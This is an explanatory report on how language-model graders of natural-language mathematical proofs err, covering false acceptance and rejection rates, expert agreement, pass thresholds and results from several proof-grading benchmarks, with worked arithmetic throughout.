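# How language-model graders of mathematical proofs err: leniency, missed gaps and self-preference

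## What a proof grader does and how its errors are counted

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Mathematicians write nearly all proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, for readers who can fill in the routine steps. Language models now write proofs in the same style for competition problems, university exercises and research questions, and they produce far more than people have time to read. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team behind First Proof, which tests AI systems on research-level problems, calls grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. So researchers and AI developers increasingly use language models to grade proofs. This report calls the model that grades a proof the *model grader*, and the model or person that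 wrote it the *proof writer*.

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof with certainty by verifying every inference mechanically, but only if someone has written the proof in Lean's formal language, with each definition and step in full. An ordinary written proof leaves assumptions implicit, uses words loosely and skips steps. Programs that translate such text into formal language still handle its breadth and ambiguity poorly, as Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* Lean also certifies only the formal statement, which may differ from what the prose meant.

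Checking a final answer is much easier than grading a proof. On MathArena, an evaluation platform from ETH Zurich, a language model compares each final answer with the known one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that the model's verdicts match the true labels on 99.65% of responses. Proofs are harder to check by comparison, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no lines in common, and a flawed proof ends with the same conclusion as a correct one.

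### What goes in and what comes out

A model grader always receives the problem and the candidate proof. It may also receive a *reference solution* (a known correct proof) and a marking scheme that assigns points to particular steps. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests graders with both aids and with neither.

The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of n^k in base 2n exceeds d once the odd number n is large enough. The marking scheme in *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gives one point for a formula for each digit, three for rearranging the formula into a form that can be bounded, two for the bound, and one for choosing how large n must be. A proof loses the last point if it never shows that n^k has at most k digits in base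 2n.

The grader returns a pass/fail verdict or a score, which on olympiad problems usually runs from 0 to 7. Under most prompts, it must also give reasons. A sample prompt in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) requires an integer score, a detailed assessment and a list of specific errors, which must be empty if the score is 7. Some projects combine several verdicts into one. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical computer science, a cheap model compares the candidate proof with the known proof four times, and the candidate passes if at least three verdicts are favourable.

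### Gaps, fatal errors and recoverable errors

A *gap* is a step whose conclusion does not follow from what the proof has stated or what the reader may assume. Petrov and colleagues give a clear example from Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025. In a proof about the roots of a polynomial, the model showed that a certain quantity must be zero for one index. It then wrote that "continuing this logic" the quantity would be zero for every index, and used this to derive the contradiction it needed. The proof did not justify extending the result from one index to all of them.

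That gap is also a *fatal error*, because the whole argument depends on what is missing. A *recoverable error* is a local fault, such as a slip in notation, that a small correction or an extra line of justification would fix. The distinction comes from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose *AdvancedMathBench* includes VerifierBench, a test set for graders. They ask experts to read each proof to the end and mark both kinds of error. Models often make a trivial slip early and a fatal error much later, so an annotator who stopped at the first error would miss the fatal one. A gap can be either kind. Omitting a line of algebra is recoverable, but omitting the lemma that contains the main difficulty usually is not.

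### Counting the errors

A grader can err in two ways when measured against an expert's pass/fail labels. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of proofs experts judged flawed that the grader passes. The *false rejection rate* is the share of proofs experts judged valid that the grader fails. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the grader's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones.

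Suppose that experts have judged 100 proofs and found 30 valid and 70 flawed. A grader accepts 95% of the valid proofs and 40% of the flawed ones. On average the result looks like this:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 30 valid proofs | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| 70 flawed proofs | 28 | 42 |

The false acceptance rate is 40%, the false rejection rate is 5%, and balanced accuracy is the average of 95% and 60%, or 77.5%. Even so, 28 of the 56.5 proofs the grader accepts, about half, are flawed. Its rejections are far more reliable, since 42 of the 43.5 proofs it rejects are flawed.

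By plain accuracy, the grader gets 70.5 of the 100 proofs right, barely more than the 70 that a rule rejecting every proof unread would get. Balanced accuracy gives that rule 50%, which is why researchers prefer it when valid and flawed proofs are unequal in number. Kong and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which penalises a gap between them more than the ordinary average does. Here it comes to 73.5%.

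The share of flawed proofs among the accepted ones depends heavily on the mix of valid and flawed proofs being graded, which balanced accuracy ignores. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected university-level proofs, of which experts passed 67.7%. With that mix, the same imaginary grader would accept about 77 of every 100 proofs, and only one in six of those would be flawed. The seven weakest models that Petrov and colleagues tested on the 2025 USAMO produced 168 solutions, of which only one earned full marks. If only that one counts as valid, the grader would accept about 68 solutions, and 67 of them would be flawed. A lenient grader is therefore much more dangerous on hard problems, even if its error rates stay the same.

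The term "false negative" has opposite meanings in different papers. Naik and colleagues treat finding an error as the positive result, so their false negative is a flawed proof that the grader accepted. Kong and colleagues treat a valid proof as the positive result, so theirs is a valid proof that the grader rejected. The imaginary grader has a false negative rate of 40% by the first definition and 5% by the second. Gonzalez and colleagues use the second definition, and also call the rate of false acceptance the leniency rate and the rate of false rejection the harshness rate. From here on, this report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection", even when a paper uses other terms.

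A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. If a grader rejects a flawed proof over a harmless piece of notation and misses the fatal error, its verdict still counts as correct in all the figures above. Kong and colleagues therefore also check the grader's stated reasons against the experts' analysis.

### Score bias and the 2025 olympiad study

*Leniency* is a systematic tendency to grade more generously than experts. When a grader gives points, the simplest measure of leniency is *score bias*, the average of the grader's score minus the expert's score. A positive value means the grader is too generous.

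*Proof or Bluff?* was an early comparison of model graders with human experts. Eleven models attempted the six USAMO problems four times each, and experts marked the solutions. Three model graders then marked the same solutions. Each model grader had the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a finished grading. The totals below are out of 42, and the last row gives the average across all eleven models that wrote proofs.

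| Proof writer | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

The score bias is about +4.8 points for o4-mini, +12.9 for Claude 3.7 and +14.1 for o3-mini. In the most extreme case, o3-mini gave its own solutions nearly 22 times the experts' total. Subtracting a constant from o3-mini's scores would not recover the experts' ranking, because it did not inflate every score by the same amount. It ranked QwQ first, although the experts put that model near the bottom, and it ranked the May version of DeepSeek-R1, the experts' favourite, ninth of eleven.

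These graders are long out of date, and the study covered only six problems. The graders also had a harder task than passing or failing a proof, because they had to decide how much credit a failed attempt deserved. Later that year, several members of the same group found that newer models agreed with experts much more closely when they only had to pass or fail each proof. How close this agreement can get also depends on the experts.

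### How far experts agree

All of these rates rely on the expert's label being correct. The largest public study of how experts make such labels is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it, labelled 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect, following guidelines on how much a correct proof may omit. They could abstain, and they flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain.

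Two judges graded about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of it. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p of about 5%. Assuming independence probably makes this estimate too low, because both experts may well miss the same subtle flaw and agree on a wrong label. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented.

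Even a 5% error rate in the expert labels distorts a grader's measured error rate. Suppose a single expert with that error rate labels the same 100 proofs. The expert would label 32 proofs "valid", including 28.5 of the 30 valid ones and 3.5 of the 70 flawed ones. A grader that never made a mistake would reject those 3.5, so its measured false rejection rate would be 11%. Some of a good grader's apparent harshness may therefore be due to expert error.

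The same arithmetic applies to claims that a grader has reached human level. In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 matched the experts' labels on 89.3% of test proofs in a single pass, close to the 90.4% rate at which two experts agree with each other. Because both experts make mistakes, that rate is lower than the rate at which an error-free grader would match one expert, which is about 95% by the corpus's estimate.

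Agreement is lower in other settings. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant each graded the same 30 student submissions in a proof-based course. They chose the same category for solution quality 86.7% of the time, with a low of 70% on one part of the problem, and again they often disagreed because one had missed an error. Scores from 0 to 7 leave more room to differ. On the 48 olympiad solutions that Ospanov and colleagues prepared, two experts gave identical scores 58% of the time and scores within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model grader that differs from the expert by one point on such a problem has therefore not clearly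 made a mistake. *GTBench* (2026), a graph-theory benchmark, treats partial credit on open-ended proofs as inherently subjective.

Researchers handle disagreement between experts in different ways. Gonzalez and colleagues assign each problem to two experts where they can, and a third settles disputes. For the second batch of First Proof, in June 2026, two or three mathematicians refereed each solution. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses their reports to build a test for graders, keeping only the solutions that every referee found essentially flawless or that every referee sent back for major revisions. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline proofs, so a grader's error rate on the test is probably lower than it would be on the full set.

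One can also avoid the need for experts by starting from a false statement. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test prompts models to prove claims that a research paper has refuted, so any claimed proof must be wrong. A collection of such proofs could reveal false acceptances but not false rejections, because it contains no valid proofs.

### Where the pass line falls

Two experts can see the same flaw in a proof and still disagree about whether the proof passes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two grading policies that can give opposite verdicts on the same proof. The first demands a rigorous olympiad solution and treats a missing nontrivial argument as a substantial fault, even when the intended strategy is obvious. The second accepts expert-level sketches of research proofs. It counts an omission as minor, even when the omitted lemma is hard to fill in, if the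 solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent approach to proving it, and nobody has found a reason why the approach fails.

Whether a grader has made an error also depends on the score a proof needs to count as correct. A solution to the USAMO digit problem that never shows that n^k has at most k digits earns 6 out of 7. In their main analysis of proofs with point scores, Naik and colleagues count only a 7 as correct, but in a second analysis they also count a 6. A grader that passes this solution therefore makes a false acceptance in the first analysis and a correct judgment in the second.

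Gonzalez and colleagues set the passing score at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, to separate oversights from errors. One of their problems gives a fact about sets containing exactly half the vertices of a graph. The natural proof has to apply that fact to larger sets, which takes one extra remark about choosing a subset. A proof without the remark passes with 0.9 if the writer clearly had it in mind and fails with 0.75 if the writer seems to think the fact covers larger sets directly, so the grader has to guess what the writer understood.

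Grading tends to be more forgiving in research mathematics. In Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), referees who did not know which system wrote a solution rated it as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The organisers counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch. Some solutions were so close to that line that the best system's result was given as "six or seven" of ten problems. In the third batch, in October 2026, a proof passed if its average referee score for correctness was at least 0.5, which again allowed minor errors that a writer could readily correct. The top system passed nine of ten. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the rubric changed.

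## How often flawed proofs pass and valid proofs fail

QEDBench, by Gonzalez and colleagues, is the most detailed public count of how often model graders pass flawed proofs and fail valid ones in university mathematics. Its 272 problems come from textbooks and qualifying examinations in ten subjects, from analysis and abstract algebra to algorithms and graph theory. The team reworded each problem to make it harder for a model to recall a published solution. Five models wrote proofs: Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training then spent over 1,000 hours marking more than 1,300 proofs.

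Seven models graded the same proofs, using a marking scheme specific to each problem. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the schemes, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and experts revised them to match their own standards. The schemes are thorough. The one for the graph problem about sets of half the vertices spells out the induction, the inequality it depends on and the points deducted for each likely error, so it gives the grader most of a correct proof. The prompt asked for the score before the justification, so a model that does not reason before answering had to score the proof before it could check it line by line.

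### Error rates on university proofs

Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. All three graders below passed more, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed far more than the other two.

| Grader | Proofs passed | False acceptance | False rejection | Flawed share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18% |

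The two approximate false rejection rates and the last column follow from the published figures. For example, of every 100 proofs, 32.3 are flawed, and GPT-5.2 Pro passes 38% of those, or 12.3. Since it passes 74.1 proofs in total, it must pass 61.8 of the 67.7 valid ones and reject the other 5.9, or about 9% of the valid proofs.

A pass rate close to the experts' is weak evidence that a grader is accurate. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest, less than five points off, but only because its errors partly cancel out. Out of 100 proofs, it passes about 13 flawed ones and fails about 8 valid ones, so it misgrades about 21. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate is slightly further from the experts', but it misgrades fewer proofs, about 18 in 100.

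Some false acceptances are near misses. If an expert gives a proof 0.75 because of one isolated error and the grader gives it 0.9, that counts as a false acceptance, as does giving full marks to a worthless proof. Near misses were common in analysis, where many proofs had a sound structure and one subtle flaw, such as confusing pointwise with uniform convergence. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by only 0.13 on average.

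The same leniency appeared when Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a plain pass or fail, so the scoring scale did not cause it. A regression found almost no extra generosity towards a grader's own model family, so self-preference did not cause it either. A stricter marking scheme, which penalised advanced theorems used without derivation, had little effect on the scores. Under it, the average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell from 0.957 to 0.926, and the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had marked only with the looser scheme, so this comparison cannot show whether the grader applied the stricter one correctly.

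### Generous in combinatorics, harsh in complex analysis

The same study found that graders can be too generous in one subject and too harsh in another. In combinatorics, the score bias on the 0-to-1 scale was +0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick and +0.30 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max. In complex analysis, it was −0.14 for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.15 for xAI's Grok 4. DeepSeek-V3 is harsh in complex analysis even though it passes more proofs overall than the experts do.

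Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of proof each subject requires. A combinatorics proof often has to construct something new, such as a one-to-one correspondence between two sets, and a grader may reward an argument that looks rigorous without checking that the construction works. Complex analysis relies on standard techniques, and graders deduct points when a proof skips the routine steps of a contour integral, even though experts accept the omission.

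Part of the reversal may be arithmetic, though. A grader could accept 40% of flawed proofs and reject 10% of valid ones in every subject, and still look lenient in a hard subject and harsh in an easy one. If 30 of 100 proofs are valid, it passes 55 (27 valid and 28 flawed), which is 25 too many. If 95 are valid, it passes an average of 87.5 (85.5 valid and 2 flawed), which is 7.5 too few. The two kinds of error cancel out when 80% of the proofs are valid.

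QEDBench's subjects differ in this way. In combinatorics, the experts passed 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs, 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 72.7% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. In complex analysis, the proof writers earned nearly full marks, so a grader had little room to be too generous. The experts' habit of accepting unstated steps probably matters as well, because a bias of −0.15 requires either frequent or large deductions. Separating the two explanations would require false acceptance and false rejection rates for each subject, because an average difference in scores combines both kinds of error.

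### A test made of hard cases

Kong and colleagues' VerifierBench tests graders on 888 model-written proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying examinations and a university contest. Experts marked the first fatal error in each proof and every recoverable error before it, and explained their judgment. One proof tries to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Its fifth step mixes up a sign convention, which the experts marked as recoverable. The error in its ninth step is fatal because the proof has shown that any shortest curve must be a circle, but never shows that a shortest curve exists.

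The graders saw the problem and the proof but no reference solution. Each graded every proof four times at its highest reasoning effort, and the table gives the averages. The labels "xhigh" and "high" are reasoning settings of GPT-5.5.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 26.7% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5-high | 78.4% | 26.2% | 76% |
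| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 44.8% | 73% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 36.9% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 67% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 61.3% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 66% |

The variation comes more from how strict the graders are than from how well they tell valid proofs from flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.6 have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Gemini accepts 51% of the flawed proofs and Kimi accepts 37%. Claude Opus 4.8 rejects fewer than 4% of valid proofs but accepts more than 60% of flawed ones. GPT-5.5 accepts only about a quarter of the flawed proofs but rejects a fifth of the valid ones.

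A strict grader also rejects some flawed proofs for reasons the experts do not share. Kong and colleagues give each correct rejection full credit if its reasons match the experts' analysis, three quarters if it finds the main error but misses or adds lesser ones, and half if the match is poor. The average credit per correct rejection is about 0.75 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus catches far fewer flawed proofs, but its reasons for rejecting them usually match the experts'.

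These rates are not estimates for ordinary proofs, because the team selected the 888 proofs to be hard to grade consistently. They had Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, grade each candidate proof several times. They then removed the proofs that got largely consistent verdicts and kept plausible ones whose verdicts varied. They measured this variation by the entropy of the verdicts, which is zero when all verdicts agree and highest when they split evenly.

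If a grader always rejects 60 plainly wrong proofs out of 100 flawed ones and accepts the other 40, which are more plausible, half the time, its false acceptance rate is 20% on all 100 but 50% on the 40 that the filter keeps. The filter also raises the false rejection rate, because it removes valid proofs that always pass and keeps those that the grader sometimes rejects. It may also hide failures on well-concealed flaws. VerifierBench probably has too few of these, because a flawed proof that Intern-S2 accepts every time is filtered out as clear-cut.

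The labels raise the false acceptance rate further, because a proof counts as valid only if the experts found neither a fatal nor a recoverable error. Passing a sound proof with one notation slip therefore counts as a false acceptance, though many mathematicians would also pass it. The experts also saw model-written assessments while they worked. They were told not to trust these, but the assessments may still have influenced some labels.

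The filter and the label rule apply equally to every grader in the table, so the table is better evidence of how graders compare than of how often each errs in practice. The comparison is not perfectly fair to Intern-S2, because the test consists of proofs that it found hard to judge.

### Valid proofs that graders reject

GPT-5.5-xhigh, the strongest grader on VerifierBench, rejects valid proofs mainly because it is too strict. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that it had rejected and found that in 94 of them it had penalised something harmless, such as a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or an unimportant choice of notation. The much weaker Intern-S2 rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112.

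The prompt may have contributed to the rejection of valid proofs, because it told graders to judge conservatively when a step was plausible but under-justified, and to treat a claim as correct only if the proof adequately justified it. But every grader received the same prompt, and Claude Opus 4.8 still accepted nearly all the valid proofs. The problem grows with harder mathematics. On a subset of 91 proofs of qualifying-examination problems, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted only 53% of the valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96%.

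*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade proofs of 200 problems, from middle school to undergraduate level. Its verdicts on 240 proofs had a Matthews correlation of 0.88 with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most disagreements came from Gemini being too strict. When a proof correctly used a non-trivial, unfamiliar theorem, Gemini tended to call it incomplete for not starting from first principles, even though the problem didn't require that.

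The prompt in that study told the grader to check for ten named faults, including "vague argument" and "incomplete proof", and to fail the proof if it found any of them. The grader therefore had to fail a proof for poor presentation as well as for a false step.

A stricter grader can be more accurate. Guo and colleagues had three models grade the same proofs. Of the 200 proofs by OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 32.5%, DeepSeek-R1 46.5% and ByteDance's Doubao-1.6 63.5%. If Gemini's verdicts were about right, Doubao passed at least 62 of o3's 135 flawed proofs, a false acceptance rate of about 46%. The three graders ranked the proof writers in nearly the same order, so their verdicts were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how many proofs were correct.

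*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) describes a valid proof that failed because of a single remark. The benchmark takes lemmas, the smaller results that support a paper's main theorems, from new research preprints and adds the definitions needed to read each one on its own. One lemma gives a condition for a certain kind of map to exist between two spaces. GPT-5 wrote a seven-step proof and remarked in passing in one step that a neighbourhood had an additional property. That property does not hold in general, but the proof never uses it.

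Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted all seven steps. GPT-5, acting as grader, wrote that the main argument was correct and that the false claim was "not used later", but it still marked the step as incorrect. The rule was that one failed step fails the proof, so GPT-5 rejected it.

Peyronnet and colleagues count this rejection as unwarranted. Under VerifierBench's labels, the remark would probably be a recoverable error, so the proof would be flawed and GPT-5's verdict correct.

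Grading step by step makes over-strictness worse, because each step is another chance to find a fault, and a single fault fails the proof even if it is minor. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 accepted 49 of its own 120 proofs when it judged each as a whole, but only 25 when every step had to pass. For proofs by Gemini 3.1, the number accepted fell from 37 to 10. Peyronnet and colleagues regard the step-by-step figures as a lower bound on the number of correct proofs.

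### How many accepted research proofs experts confirm

LemmaBench also estimates how likely a proof of a research result is to be right when a grader accepts it. In September 2025, the benchmark had about 240 usable lemmas. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote proofs and graded their own. Mathematicians reviewed 44 accepted proofs and confirmed 83% of those from GPT-5, 80% from DeepSeek-R1 and 67% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reviewed only 10 to 20 proofs per model, so the gap between the highest and lowest figures amounts to two or three proofs.

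The mathematicians did not review rejected proofs, so the study cannot give a false rejection rate, but it does allow a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate. GPT-5 accepted 12.3% of its own proofs, or about 30, and about five of those were flawed if the reviewed sample was typical. If nearly all of the 210 rejected proofs were also flawed, GPT-5 accepted between 2% and 3% of its flawed proofs. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 7% of its own proofs, gives the same range. The two graders may have been equally good at rejecting flawed proofs, with Gemini's acceptances less reliable only because it wrote fewer valid proofs.

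These rates are far below the 38% for GPT-5.2 Pro on QEDBench, even though GPT-5 is the older model. The most likely reason is that most failed attempts at research lemmas in 2025 were easy to spot, while the flawed proofs in QEDBench were often nearly right. But valid proofs were so rare that between a sixth and a third of the accepted proofs were still wrong.

Experts have not yet reviewed LemmaBench's April 2026 batch. Peyronnet and colleagues expect at least as many accepted proofs to be correct as in 2025, because the models have improved. However, the graders disagree so often that some must be making many errors. Of the 120 proofs that GPT-5.5 wrote, GPT-5.5 accepted 49, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 62 and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79. GPT-5.5 and Gemini therefore disagreed on at least 30 proofs, and one of them was wrong each time. Of the 120 proofs that Gemini wrote, GPT-5.5 accepted 37 and Gemini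 accepted 83, so they disagreed on at least 46. The counts do not show which grader was right more often.

### Recent graders with a reference solution

Two studies from the second half of 2026 suggest lower error rates for graders that see a known proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive open models on 1,000 olympiad solutions with expert scores, and two leading commercial models on 200 of them. A score of at least 6 out of 7 counted as a pass. The paper's figures for agreement with the experts and related statistics imply the following error rates.

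| Grader | Proofs graded | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | 18% | 11% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1,000 | 28% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 17% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 18% | 11% |

The commercial models were not clearly better than the best of the cheap ones. The comparison is imprecise because the sample of 200 came from only 30 problems and each commercial model graded it once. Grayzel found that the cheap models' agreement with experts typically changed by about two percentage points between runs.

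GPT-OSS-120B accepted 18% of the flawed olympiad solutions but 61% of the flawed proofs in VerifierBench. On VerifierBench, the grader had no reference solution, the proofs were ones on which another model had wavered, the mathematics was more advanced, and even a recoverable error made a proof count as flawed. The two studies cannot separate the effects of these four differences. A grader's false acceptance rate depends on the test, so quoting it without naming the test can mislead by a factor of three.

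Research proofs are not necessarily harder to grade when a reference solution is available. The grader for the theoretical computer science benchmark *TCS-BENCH* agreed with experts on more than 90% of a set of 50 valid and 50 flawed proofs. It made fewer than ten errors, so even if all of them were false acceptances, it passed fewer than 20% of the flawed proofs. This result may somewhat overstate the grader's accuracy, because the team used an automatic optimiser to tune its prompt for this task.

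Even a grader with low error rates can distort a benchmark. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, to measure how much the paper's training data improved a model's proofs of textbook exercises. Given a reference solution, the grader reviewed each proof eight times and passed it only if no review found a substantive error. The pass rate rose from 13.3% to 43.9%.

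Suppose, for illustration, that this procedure accepts 10% of flawed proofs and rejects 19% of valid ones, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did on the olympiad solutions. The pass rate then equals 0.81 times the share of valid proofs plus 0.10 times the share of flawed ones, which implies that about 5% of proofs were valid before training and 48% after. The weak model's pass rate would be more than twice its share of valid proofs, while the trained model's would be slightly below its share. About 70% of the weak model's accepted proofs would have been flawed. The real error rates may differ considerably from these, and they may vary between models, since a weak model's flaws are often easier to see.

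### What happens when a system can try again

A benchmark usually grades one proof per problem, but in practice a system may write several proofs and keep one that the grader accepts. This gives a lenient grader more chances to pass a flawed proof.

Suppose all four of a model's attempts at a problem are flawed, and the grader has GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate of 38% on QEDBench. The grader rejects each attempt with probability 0.62. If the verdicts are independent, it rejects all four with probability 0.62⁴, or about 15%, so at least one flawed proof passes 85% of the time. With eight flawed attempts, the figure is 98%. A grader with a false acceptance rate of 10% passes at least one of four flawed attempts 34% of the time, and at least one of sixteen 81% of the time.

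Independence here means that the grader's verdict on one attempt does not change the probability that it will pass the next. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because attempts by the same model often share an idea, and with it a flaw. A grader that misses or catches the flaw in one attempt will probably do the same in the others. In the extreme case where all four verdicts are always the same, the chance that a flawed proof passes stays at 38%.

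A result from *TCS-BENCH* suggests that a grader's verdicts depend much more on the proof than on chance. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs after several separate critiques, the critiques were unanimous 93.4% of the time. Many of those proofs were presumably valid, and the figure covers repeated verdicts on one proof rather than on different attempts. But grading four attempts that contain nearly the same argument is similar to grading one proof four times.

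The chance that at least one of four flawed attempts passes should lie between 38% and 85%. Suppose that on one problem in five, all the attempts share a flaw that the grader always misses. For the overall pass rate to stay at 38%, the grader must pass 22.5% of flawed attempts on the remaining problems. If it passes those independently, the chance that at least one of four passes is 71% across all problems. Correlation lowers the risk somewhat, but it also means that on some problems every flawed attempt passes, so the verdicts give no sign of a mistake.

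Even when one of the four attempts is valid, the system may still choose a flawed one. Suppose the other three are flawed, the verdicts are independent, and the grader, like GPT-5.2 Pro, passes 38% of flawed proofs and fails about 9% of valid ones. If the system picks at random from the proofs that pass, it picks a flawed one about 48% of the time.

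## How unjustified steps get accepted

The flaws graders miss most often are steps asserted without adequate support. Kong and colleagues took the flawed VerifierBench proofs that two graders had wrongly accepted and sorted them by type of error. Unjustified leaps accounted for 46% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's false acceptances and 40% of Intern-S2's. False mathematical statements accounted for only about 4% and 6%, respectively.

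Part of the difference may reflect how often models make each kind of error. But in Intern-S2's own failed proofs on a companion test, leaps outnumbered false statements by only 41 to 18, compared with seven to one among the flaws it missed as a grader. The two sets contain different proofs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that leaps are harder to catch. A grader can refute a false statement with a counterexample, but to catch a leap it has to notice that an argument is missing, often when the claim itself is true.

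### One faulty step, graded four ways

Suppose a proof writer has to show that the product of any n consecutive positive integers is divisible by n, and submits this:

> Let p be a prime dividing n. Since p is at most n, one of the n integers is a multiple of p, so the product is 0 modulo p. This holds for every prime dividing n, so the product is 0 modulo n.

The last inference, that a number is 0 modulo n (divisible by n) if it is 0 modulo every prime factor of n, is invalid. For n = 4, the only prime to check is 2, and the number 2 is 0 modulo 2 but not modulo 4. The submission therefore proves only that a product of four consecutive integers is even. Naik and colleagues include this inference in a list of common non-sequiturs that they give to graders.

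The theorem is true all the same, because one of any n consecutive integers is a multiple of n itself. A grader might respond to the faulty step in any of these ways:

| What the grader does | What it might write | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the error | "Divisibility by each prime factor of n does not give divisibility by n, as the number 2 shows for n = 4. The theorem remains unproved." | Fail |
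| Repeats the inference | "The product is 0 modulo each prime dividing n, and hence 0 modulo n. This step is correct." | Pass |
| Supplies the missing argument | "The product is 0 modulo n, since one of the n integers is a multiple of n. This step is correct." | Pass |
| Names the flaw but passes the proof | "The proof overlooks repeated prime factors, as in n = 4. The method is sound and the conclusion is true, so I deduct a little: 0.9 out of 1." | Pass |

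A grader that supplies the missing argument completes the proof itself and credits the author with reasoning the author did not provide. All three failures produce the same passing grade, so a reader can distinguish them only by checking the grader's written reasons.

### Repeating the faulty inference

Naik and colleagues read the explanations graders gave when accepting flawed olympiad proofs. They published two cases from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They prompted the model to analyse a solution and decide whether it was correct, with no reference solution or marking scheme to consult.

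In one case, the proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the grader repeated the flawed reasoning verbatim and approved it. Subtracting one inequality from another is a simple error of this type. For example, 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 are both true, but subtracting the second from the first gives 2 > 3, which is false. A grader can copy out this subtraction and call it valid without checking it.

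The same model caught the error when a different prompt told it to identify each claim, find the premises the claim depends on, and check whether the claim follows from them, so it was capable of the mathematics involved. Naik and colleagues report that this failure was prevalent in all the models they examined, though they give no counts.

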